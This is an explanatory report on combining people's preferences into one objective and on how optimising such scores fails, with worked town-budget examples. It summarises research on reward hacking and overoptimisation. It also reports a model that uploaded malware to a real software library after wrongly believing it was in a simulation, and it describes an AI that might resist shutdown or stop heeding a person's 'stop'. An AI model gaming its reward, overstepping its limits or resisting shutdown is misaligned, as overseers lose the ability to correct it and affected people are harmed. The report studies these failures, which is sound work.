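|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 1 | **102** | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | **162** | 2 | **9** |
| C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 144 | **4** | 6 |

The sum is highest under A because Omar gains so much from it. If he could share his gains, all three might be better off than under B or C, but maximising the sum doesn't require him to share. The product, which comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, depends on proportional changes. Moving from A to B divides Omar's utility by 11 but multiplies Ruth's by 9 and Lena's by 2, so the product rises. The minimum, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, is highest under C, where nobody gets less than 4. The median depends only on the utility of the person in the middle and is highest under B.

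*How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* prefers the product because it is less sensitive to utility monsters. It also claims, mistakenly, that the product maximises what a randomly chosen human can expect. The sum does that, which is Harsanyi's argument for it. A randomly chosen resident can expect 34 under A and less than 7 under B. The product maximises the average logarithm of utility, which rises more and more slowly as a person becomes better off.

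The results change if the builder alters Lena's numbers. Her utilities have no natural unit, so the builder could multiply them all by 30. The builder could instead raise her zero point by 1.9, which means subtracting 1.9 from each of her utilities.

| Rule | Original choice | Lena's numbers multiplied by 30 | Lena's zero point raised by 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | C | A |
| Product | B | B | C |
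| Minimum | C | B | C |
| Median | B | A | B |

Multiplying Lena's numbers by 30 changes the choice under every rule except the product. Each policy's product becomes 30 times as large, so the order stays the same. The product is therefore useful when nobody can say how Lena's units compare with Omar's. The sum now picks C, Lena's favourite, so she has a reason to ask for bigger units. The median now picks A, her least favourite, because her 30 is now the middle number.

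Raising Lena's zero point by 1.9 doesn't change which policy has the highest sum, since every policy loses the same amount. But the product for B drops from 162 to 8.1, while the product for C drops only from 144 to 75.6. A rise of more than 0.4 is enough to make C's product the highest. In Nash's theory, the zero point is what a person would get if the parties failed to agree, so A is no longer acceptable to Lena, who would do better by walking away. Lena can therefore get her way by finding a slightly better alternative to the agreement, or by pretending to have one. People with nowhere else to go, like the clinic's patients, could do this only by pretending.

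The person who is worst off, or claims to be, can control the minimum most easily. Omar can get A by claiming that B and C are worth only 0.5 to him. Someone who really is badly off can have the same effect. If a fourth resident got 0.3 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.1 from C, A would have the highest minimum. Choosing A over C would give the fourth resident 0.2 more, but Ruth would get 5 less and Lena 3 less. An authority that searched hard for a higher minimum might spend the whole budget on tiny improvements for one person.

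The median limits the influence of extreme claims, but also of extreme losses. If B gave Lena −1,000 instead of 2, its median would still be 9. In a town of 1,000, a system that searched for the highest median could take everything from 499 residents to benefit the other 501.

A builder should therefore choose the rule whose weak point is hardest for anyone to manipulate. The sum suits decisions where an outside measure, such as years of healthy life, fixes the scale. The product needs a zero point that people can't easily misstate or change. It also helps to try all four rules before choosing, because the choice matters mainly when their results differ. In that case the builder is deciding between Omar and Lena, and ought to be able to defend the decision to both.

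### Choosing by lottery

Choosing at random can resolve a Condorcet cycle. A maximal lottery, the rule behind Nash learning, gives each option a probability, set so that no other lottery would beat it on average in majority votes. In the town's cycle, Roads beats Even by a margin of 700, Even beats Schools by 200 and Schools beats Roads by 100. With three options in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so Roads gets 20%, Even 10% and Schools 70%.

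To check this, suppose someone proposes Roads instead of the lottery. The lottery has a 70% chance of choosing Schools, which beats Roads by 100, and a 10% chance of choosing Even, which loses to Roads by 700. The expected margins are 70 each way, so they cancel out. The same happens if someone proposes either of the other two plans. Schools gets most of the probability because the only plan that beats it, Even, loses heavily to Roads.

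Randomising always gives the town an answer that no majority can improve on, at least on average. If the drivers' association submitted five near-identical versions of Roads, they would share the 20% between them, so the extra copies wouldn't help. The lottery also matches the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee when each person answers a single comparison.

But if one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, so it doesn't share power in the way people may expect from a lottery. Under the parents' original preferences, Even beat both other plans, so the drivers would never get Roads. Drawing one resident at random and adopting that person's favourite would give Roads a 45% chance. The maximal lottery also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, and voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings.

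Repeated decisions can reduce the role of luck. The town could adopt Schools in seven years out of ten, Roads in two and Even in one. It can't do that with a single irreversible decision, such as selling the clinic's building, and the losers then have a strong reason to demand another draw.

| Rule | How failure shows |
|---|---|
| Sum | The total rises while most people's utility falls, and a few people account for most of it |
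| Product | People report better alternatives to the agreement just before each decision |
| Minimum | The same person's answers decide one choice after another |
| Median | The middle improves while those at the bottom lose more each year |
| Maximal lottery | Losers ask for a new draw, or a small shift in votes changes the odds sharply |

### Letting groups get their own way

All of these rules produce one decision that applies to everybody, which is often unnecessary. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* describes three people with equal stakes choosing a colour for their shared apartment. Two want red and one wants blue. Painting everything purple would please none of them, so the essay suggests using blue in the third of the apartment where the person who wants it spends the most time, and red everywhere else.

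Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person gets 10 if their own part is the colour they want, 4 if it is purple and 0 otherwise. An all-red apartment gives a total of 20, and an all-purple one gives 12. Giving each person their preferred colour in their own part gives 30, and everyone gets 10.

The essay proposes organising a whole society this way. Each group of people who want similar things would have its own domain, with its size depending on how much the members have at stake. A minority would get a place that suits it, whereas a single combined decision would move the world towards its preferences too slightly for anybody to notice. People could move between domains or live alone.

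A defender of aggregation can point out that separate colours win under the sum, the product and the minimum, and tie with all red under the median. Aggregation looked worse only because the list of options left out separate colours. A builder who optimises for a sum can add separate domains to the list, and the system will choose them whenever they give the highest total. The essay's proposal also needs a measure of each person's stake to determine how large a domain should be, which brings back the problem of weights.

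Effects across borders are a more serious difficulty. Suppose the blue tenant takes up the drums, which is worth 3 to her and makes each of her two flatmates worse off by 2. Letting her do as she likes in her own room lowers the total by 1. If the noise made each flatmate worse off by only 1, her drumming would raise the total by 1. Korinek and Balwit make the same point about AI systems that affect people who haven't agreed and receive no compensation. The aim is to weigh such effects properly, since eliminating them all would often sacrifice too much. The flatmates could bargain with her instead, but someone would first have to decide whether they have a right to quiet or she has a right to drum.

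Competition can also cross the borders between domains. The towns that cut business taxes to attract an employer already had separate budgets, which is why each could gain at the other's expense. Each fish farm on the lake was its owner's domain, but the waste reached all of them.

Some people care about what exists in other people's domains. In *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, the pizza lover hates seafood so much that just knowing it exists offends them. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* would count such a preference only where the people who live there don't object. Regions could therefore be kept free of seafood for the pizza lover, unless somebody there wants it.

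Separate domains seem right for fish recipes but less so for cruelty. Bob, who gives a chicken as much weight as a human, could do nothing about a factory farm next door if its owner wanted it, unless the chickens also had a say. Children may also be unable to leave the domain their parents chose. The signs that separate domains are failing are people who want to leave and can't, and harms that keep crossing from one domain into another.

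### Agreeing on norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, rather than target people's combined preferences. These would be norms that the people it affects have negotiated or would accept. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. People's preferences would still be useful as evidence about what they value.

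Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue partly that people's answers depend on what they think they are being asked. If someone asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes. A sum of these answers measures enjoyment, but the same users might think the model shouldn't write such stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. For judgements about harm, they suggest asking the people most exposed to it or, in a serious dispute, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. This last rule resembles the minimum, so it also rewards people who exaggerate their objections.

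They also doubt that anyone could optimise for all of humanity's preferences. A single system would have to infer an enormous number of wants and plan production to satisfy them, and central planners have a poor record of doing this. AI developers answer to investors and governments, so none has an incentive to build an impartial system. Self-interested parties can, however, agree on a limit that benefits them all without agreeing on how to rank every outcome.

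In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from a different starting point. They reject the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on one set of values. They describe society as a patchwork of groups with lasting disagreements, held together by courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. The quilt in the title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing one.

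They draw four conclusions for AI: systems should know more about the setting they work in, communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, those norms should keep changing with feedback, and authority should be spread across users, developers, platforms and regulators. For example, a mildly offensive joke might be acceptable from a program that helps comedians but not from one that gives technical support, and a single system that has to suit both settings will tend to be bland in each.

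The town could try this by agreeing that no service may receive less than £2.5 million. Roads and Schools each leave two services with £2 million, so the norm excludes both and the town adopts Even. Even's average rating is 6.15, which is 0.25 points lower than Roads' 6.40. The residents don't have to agree on whether a driver's 10 means more than a patient's 7.

But the norm commits only £7.5 million of the £9 million, so the town still needs a way to divide the remaining £1.5 million. The residents also had to agree on £2.5 million, presumably by a vote or a bargain, so choosing the norm itself required combining their preferences.

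Conflicts between norms cause the same trouble. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and they rely on courts and legislatures to manage such disputes. But a legislature combines preferences by voting, and a court needs some ground for preferring one side. They also give school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education* as an example of a disliked law that held because the US federal government enforced it. In many places the local norm was segregation, and the best reason to override it was the harm it did to black children. A cosmopolitan aggregate would have counted those children from the start, while a negotiated norm protects only the people the negotiators include or choose to consider.

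Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to meet this objection by requiring that norms be justified to everyone they affect, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. If the parties can't meet, a system could follow the norms they would have agreed on. This helps the powerless in principle, but whoever works out the hypothetical agreement has a great deal of influence over it. Leibo and colleagues also say little about systems powerful enough to manipulate the feedback they learn from. They call for decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack, but don't explain how to build it.

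Norms and aggregates work best together. Norms protect what people refuse to trade away, and an aggregate is used to choose among the options that remain. The combination is failing if every decision goes exactly to the limit the norms allow, or if most complaints come from people who had no part in setting that limit.

### Asking the public to write the rules

AI developers already write norms for their models, and some have asked the public to help. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed requests on which people might reasonably disagree. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

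The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average doesn't show who disagreed, since it would be the same if every participant rejected a fifth of the model's judgements or if a fifth of the participants rejected all of them. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec and may have raised the agreement.

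OpenAI tried two ways to turn the disagreements into amendments. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand, which was slower but picked up details that the automated method missed, such as a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality.

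The exercise was closer to consultation than to voting. It concentrated on views that participants shared, much as Korinek and Balwit recommend, so it didn't need a rule for settling disputes between them. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Participants all had to be able to read English, and they judged each request separately, without weighing one principle against another.

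In an earlier exercise that gave the public more control, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 US adults in 2023 to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample was meant to be representative of the population, and participants used Polis, a platform for large online discussions. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers selected guidelines by vote, grouped and rewrote them by hand as a "constitution", and trained a model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that this model showed less bias than the baseline model on nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the baseline model refused to answer.

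These results show that a model can learn from a public constitution without becoming less capable, but they don't show that it follows the principles the public chose. *C3AI* points out that nobody had yet measured how closely such a model follows any particular principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose apply to everyone.

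Anthropic wrote its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, differently. It describes the company's own intentions for its Claude models and calls itself the final authority on them. More than a dozen outside reviewers commented on it, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Its main author, Amanda Askell, told W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that she hopes to consult the major religious and political groups in the United States, and then other countries. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the document still leaves the decisions to Anthropic, and that its thoroughness makes open questions look settled.

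Anthropic has since heard from far more people, but its interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, reported in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, covered their hopes and fears rather than the rules a model should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in ways for the public to comment. Any such process may need to be repeated regularly, because opinions can change quickly. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that several teams the company funded to experiment with public input found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

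A model can also break rules that everyone accepts. Harvard Gazette reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly concluded it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. This arguably violated one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's think tank, said he would not claim Claude always follows the constitution.

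## Setting how hard to optimise

Once a builder has combined people's preferences into a score, someone has to decide how hard to optimise it. The town's system can compare three plans drawn up by engineers, or it can search every possible division of the £9 million. A wider search always finds a score at least as high, but whether it finds a better plan depends on why the score differs from the residents' welfare. Some kinds of error only reduce the benefit of extra searching, while others make it harmful.

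### Four ways for ratings to mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant describe regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects. All four can affect the average rating residents give a plan.

Regressional Goodhart happens because every rating depends partly on chance. Some residents fill in the form after a bad day, and others misread it. A plan that comes top out of thousands is probably good, but residents have probably also overrated it by chance, so its true value is usually lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the only unavoidable kind of Goodhart, since any inexact measure has it.

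In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches options unlike the ones people had in mind when they chose the measure. Suppose the council has seen road budgets of £2 million to £5 million, and found that each extra million raises the average rating by 0.4. That linear relationship is a simplification, and it may fail at £9 million because there are no potholes left to fill. The relationship can also change abruptly. For example, cutting the drains budget may make little difference until the pipes start to block and the drains flood.

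Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the wrong part of a chain of causes. Shorter waits at the clinic might improve patients' health, which puts them in a good mood, which raises their ratings. If the council serves free cake in the waiting room, patients' mood and ratings improve but their health doesn't. The council may do this without intending to deceive anyone, simply because it noticed that cheerful patients give high ratings.

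Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. For example, a contractor who knows where the raters live can resurface their streets and neglect the others. Some adversarial failures need several competing optimisers, but this one needs only the contractor. Rewards can make the problem worse. In one story, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding the snakes.

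### What more raters can fix

Asking more people reduces some of these errors but not others. The following calculation does not come from a published study. Suppose the true values of the possible plans follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of plans are within 1 of the average. Each resident's rating is the plan's true value plus a personal error with a standard deviation of 3 and an error with a standard deviation of 1 that all residents share, perhaps because they all overlook the drains. The system averages the ratings of n residents and picks the top-rated of 10,000 plans.

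Averaging divides the variance of the personal error, which is 9, by n. It doesn't affect the shared error. The variance of the average rating is therefore 1 + 1 + 9/n. The highest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the true value of the chosen plan is on average

3.85 / √(2 + 9/n).

| Raters | Average score of the top plan | Its average true value |
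|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.77 | 1.16 |
| 9 | 6.67 | 2.22 |
| 900 | 5.46 | 2.72 |
| Unlimited | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| No error of any kind | 3.85 | 3.85 |

The first 900 raters more than double the value of the chosen plan, and adding more raters after that increases it by almost nothing. The remaining gap, from 2.72 to 3.85, comes from the shared error. Without that error, the plan chosen using 900 raters would have a value of 3.83. To reduce the error, the council needs a different kind of information, such as an engineer's report or the views of people whose homes have flooded.

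*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies a formula to this kind of noise in which the share of a high score that reflects true value is the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the score. Here that share is one eleventh with a single rater and about half with 900. The share is the same at every score, so a plan with a higher score still has a higher expected value. Searching more plans brings smaller and smaller gains, but it never lowers the expected value.

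That changes if some options have noisier scores than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten. Similarly, a bad plan in the town is more likely to get the highest score if only three people have rated it than if everyone has.

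The standard correction is to shrink each score towards the average, and to shrink noisier scores more. A score of 12.77 from one rater then becomes 1.16, and a score of 5.46 from 900 raters becomes 2.72, so the second plan wins. But the council has to know how noisy each score is, and Arbital warns that a wide search tends to find the plans whose noise was underestimated.

### When more searching does harm

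The shared error in that calculation was as likely to raise a plan's score as to lower it. Leaving something out of the score, as the town did with its drains, is more dangerous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but the score includes only the first two. As the system optimises, total utility rises for a while and then falls below its starting level. The same eventually happens whichever two of the four they include.

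Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. First, if the system has limited resources and its search settles on a final state, every feature the score omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the system could still take a little more from it to increase something in the score. Second, people's utility eventually falls below any given level if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

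The philosopher Sven Neth simplifies this to two features. To apply his version to the town, let r be the condition of the roads and d the condition of the drains. The residents' welfare is r + d, and the budget allows any combination for which 2^r + 2^d is at most 20. The score counts only roads.

| Step | Roads | Drains | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spend the unused money on roads | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
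| Let the drains fall to 2 | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Let them fall to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Let them fall to −3 | 4.31 | −3 | 1.31 |
| Let them fall to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

The score rises at every step. The first step is a real improvement, but the last one loses seven points of drainage to gain about 0.01 points of road.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but thinks the second misses the main problem. The second theorem applies only if the omitted feature can fall far enough. If the drains can't go below 0 and the town starts with 2 for each service, optimising for roads raises welfare slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The theorem's conditions also exclude any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although a score can fail in such cases too.

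Neth proposes a simpler condition. Full optimisation leaves people worse off than they started if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. If the drains can't go below 0, the town meets this condition when it starts at 3 and 3, but not when it starts at 2 and 2. The council could test for it by asking residents whether they would accept the worst possible drains in return for the best possible roads. As Neth points out, these results describe only where optimisation ends up, not how soon welfare starts to fall.

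According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a score can also go badly wrong if it gives a little credit for a step towards what people want. Suppose the town is saving for a new clinic wing, which takes 50 months of saving and is worth 100 points when it opens. Opening one wing after another earns about 2 points a month. But residents like to see money in the bank, so their ratings also give 5 points for every month the account is full. A system that maximises the ratings will keep the account full and never build a wing.

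Rare but enormous errors cause a different problem. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are common enough that a very large total usually comes from one extreme value rather than several fairly large ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies scores that add an error to the true value. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields options no better than average. The same selection yields options of ever higher true value if the error's tail is light enough.

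As a rough illustration, suppose the town's software rates plans accurately, except that one plan in 10,000 triggers a fault. The fault adds an error that varies enormously but is always large enough to put the plan's score above every accurate score. Faulty plans are otherwise ordinary, with an average true value of 0.

| Plans searched | True value of the pick with normal errors and 900 raters | True value with rare, huge errors |
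|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 3.09 | 0.00 |

The software with the rare fault is better for small searches, and someone who tested it on 1,000 plans would probably recommend it. But a search of 100,000 plans will almost certainly find a faulty plan.

### What happens when developers train against a reward model

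Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that a smaller model scored highest.

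The score from the small model kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers arrived at the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Independent, bell-shaped noise can't explain the fall, because with noise of that kind the gold score would have kept rising.

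More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Some later methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of people's. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

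*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a model was trained on legal questions that had correct answers, but the reward measured something else as well as correctness. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-back questions fell from 50% to 33%. That is a difference of only 14 answers, but on a separate set of 320 questions, the model at the end of training got 141 wrong that it had originally got right, and only 4 right that it had originally got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

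Scores don't always behave this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that adds the same amount to every option's score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. It also cites work from 2025 that found conditions under which quality improves steadily, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the options that optimisation finds.

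### Stopping early

The most direct remedy is to stop optimising before quality falls. The builder sets aside a slower, more accurate measure of quality, such as interviews with residents or questions with known answers. The system optimises the faster score for a while, then the builder checks a sample of the results against the slower measure. If quality has dropped, the builder goes back to the best earlier version. The legal model's developers could have stopped after 15 steps.

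Each check costs money, and stopping at a temporary decline gives up any improvement that would have followed. The version that scores best out of many may also have been lucky, as on Chatbot Arena, so the final check needs questions that weren't used to choose it.

Neth suggests a version for cases where nobody can measure quality precisely. People only have to notice whether things are getting better or worse. If things are getting worse, people stop, try to improve the score and start again. This is realistic for public policy, though officials may have legal or institutional reasons to carry on, and an AI system might resist being switched off. It also depends on people noticing the decline in time, which the town's residents wouldn't do with the drains.

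After stopping, a developer can collect new judgements on the system's latest answers and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeating this slows the divergence between score and quality, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Staying close to the starting point

To limit KL divergence, developers subtract a penalty for it from the reward. This keeps the model where the reward model's judgements are more reliable. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that shows how this can help:

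| Answer | How often the original model gives it | Score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Third | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A model trained only to maximise the score will always give the third answer, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.40, even though the score looks reliable to anyone who mostly sees the first two answers. With a penalty, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original frequency times exp(score / penalty). At a penalty of about 0.03, the first answer is by far the most likely, because it scores almost as well as the third and was originally far more common, and average acceptability rises to 0.86. If the penalty is only 0.005, acceptability is about 0.55, so the builder has to get the strength of the penalty roughly right.

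Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. At any distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A developer who uses both therefore shouldn't count them as two independent protections.

The penalty can also fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the original model's answers are heavy-tailed, another model can reach an average score as high as one likes with a KL divergence close to zero. Suppose one answer in a million gets a score of a million because of an error. A model that gives such answers once in a thousand times, and is otherwise unchanged, raises its average score by about 1,000. Its KL divergence from the original is only 0.006, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. The penalty therefore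 barely increases, even though users gain nothing from the higher score.

When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but the best ones were so improbable that using them even 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence by 13 and the average score by less than 0.03. So this failure doesn't seem to threaten those models. But the reassuring half of the theory assumes that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

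A stricter constraint is to forbid the system from changing anything the score omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in a suitably chosen score is then a real gain. The town could keep funding for the drains at its present level and let the system divide the rest. But the town would have to remember the drains, and a builder who could list everything the score omits might be able to add it to the score instead.

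They also consider replacing the score at regular intervals, so that it always covers the features people currently care most about improving. This works in their model if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. If the system is also barred from changing omitted features, and the score trades the most valuable feature against the least valuable, the process leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that the builder would have to measure every feature and how much it matters, and people use proxies because they can't do that.

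### Choosing at random from the better options

A quantiliser, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation differently. It starts with ordinary options, such as the plans the town's engineers would draw up, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction, for example the top 1%. This makes no plan more than 100 times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from all the engineers' plans. If one in 10,000 of their plans would be a disaster, the chance of picking a disaster is at most 1%, whatever is wrong with the score.

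In the example with the faulty software, the results depend on the fraction as follows:

| Fraction the system picks from | Chance of a faulty plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 2.64 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 3.06 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 0.00 |

Unlike the maximiser, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% does no worse when it has more plans to rank. But it does no better either, and it will rarely find a plan much better than the engineers' best. The guarantee covers one decision at a time. If a system makes 100 decisions and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The builder also needs a source of options that is already safe, which is easier to find for town budgets than for problems nobody has solved.

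Quantilisers are one form of what Arbital calls mild optimisation. Arbital also describes conservative strategies, which keep to options similar to those people have already approved. A powerful system may find a loophole in the definition of "mild" or "similar", just as it would in any other score.

### Preparing for the worst aggregate

A builder who isn't sure how to combine people's preferences can take several reasonable methods, score every option under each, and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The town could use one method that counts every resident equally and another that gives drivers, parents and patients a third of the weight per group.

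| Aggregate | Roads | Schools | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every resident counts equally | 6.40 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Every group counts equally | 5.33 | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| Lower of the two | 5.33 | 5.67 | 6.15 |

Even wins. Compared with Roads, it gives the town 0.25 points less if the first aggregate is right and a full point more if the second is right. Choosing this way differs from maximising the minimum across people, because no single resident's rating decides the result.

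The method only protects people from mistakes that the aggregates don't share. Both aggregates here use the same ratings, so both leave out the drains. Adding an aggregate based on an engineer's inspection would help. But each extra aggregate rules out more options, and one badly designed aggregate can determine every decision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the extreme case, where the system might do anything to features outside the score, switching it off at once gives the best worst-case outcome.

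Arbital predicts that a sufficiently cautious system would be so inconvenient that its programmers would bypass the caution in cases that seem safe. It also warns that caution may disappear as a system learns. Suppose an AI defines human values as whatever human brains want most. While it is unsure what that is, it will treat a person shouting "stop" as useful evidence. Once it can scan a brain, it may become certain that people want heroin and no longer have any reason to listen, even though its definition of human values is still wrong.

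| Remedy | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early | Works with almost any score | Harm appears too late, or nobody wants to stop | A fresh sample does worse than the one used to decide when to stop |
| Stay close to the original | Cheap and easy to automate | Rare errors can raise the score at very little distance | A few odd results account for most of the gain |
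| Use a quantiliser | Limits the risk even if the score is badly wrong | Ordinary options include disasters, or small risks add up | Accidents become more frequent as the fraction shrinks |
| Assume the worst aggregate | Protects against choosing the wrong weights | All the aggregates share an omission, or together they block everything | One aggregate decides every case, or staff ask for exemptions |

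### Whether anyone can know the limit in advance

Each of these remedies has a setting, such as the number of steps, the size of the penalty or the fraction to pick from. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know in advance when optimisation will become harmful. They draw on theorems that compare the tail of a score's error with the tail of the true goal. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. To find out which case applies, a developer would have to describe the true goal mathematically, and could then optimise for it without a proxy.

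Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should stop optimising well short of the limit or restrict the size of their models. They think continued optimisation of such systems could end in an irreversible loss of control. They make a strong case that nobody knows where the breaking point is, but that would also leave developers unable to tell how large a safety margin they need.

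Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, are more hopeful. They ask how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support, and prove that the possible gain grows roughly with

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. If K is much lower than log M, the developer wastes information. If K is much higher, the developer risks optimising for errors. When 300 comparisons are relevant to a request, K should be about 5.7. With ten times as many, it can rise to about 8, and the possible gain increases by only about 18%.

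Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, with up to 300,000 comparisons between answers, and it fitted closely. But like Gao and colleagues in the earlier study, they used a large reward model in place of people. The theory assumes that the answers' true values are independent and follow a bell curve, and that each comparison reflects those values, perhaps with some random noise. They can therefore calculate when the comparisons stop providing information, but not whether all the labellers have overlooked the same thing.

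Each side is right about a different part of the error. By assuming that personal mistakes are the only problem, a developer can work out in advance an upper limit on how far to trust the data, just as the town could work out that 900 raters were enough. Shared mistakes and omissions may call for a much lower limit, which the developer can only find by checking results along the way.

### Whether there are true values to miss

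So far, this report has compared a score with people's true values. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, objects that people have no such values inside them to measure. What a person values has to be inferred, and the inference depends on choices that the facts don't settle, such as what counts as part of the person and what to do when their answers change over time. A parent might rate Schools at 10 in term time and at 6 during the summer holidays. The council can use either rating or average them, but it can't look up which one is correct.

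The objection is even stronger for an aggregate objective. Even if Omar, Ruth and Lena each had definite utilities, maximising the sum, the product or the minimum would lead to three different policies. The "true value" in the calculation about 900 raters is therefore partly the builder's choice.

Most of this doesn't affect Neth's version of the theorem, which needs only a ranking of possible states by how good they are, not a single correct utility function or any numbers. The ranking may leave some pairs of states unranked. The weaker conclusion that optimising the proxy misses the best outcome requires only that some state is best and that no best state has every omitted feature at its minimum.

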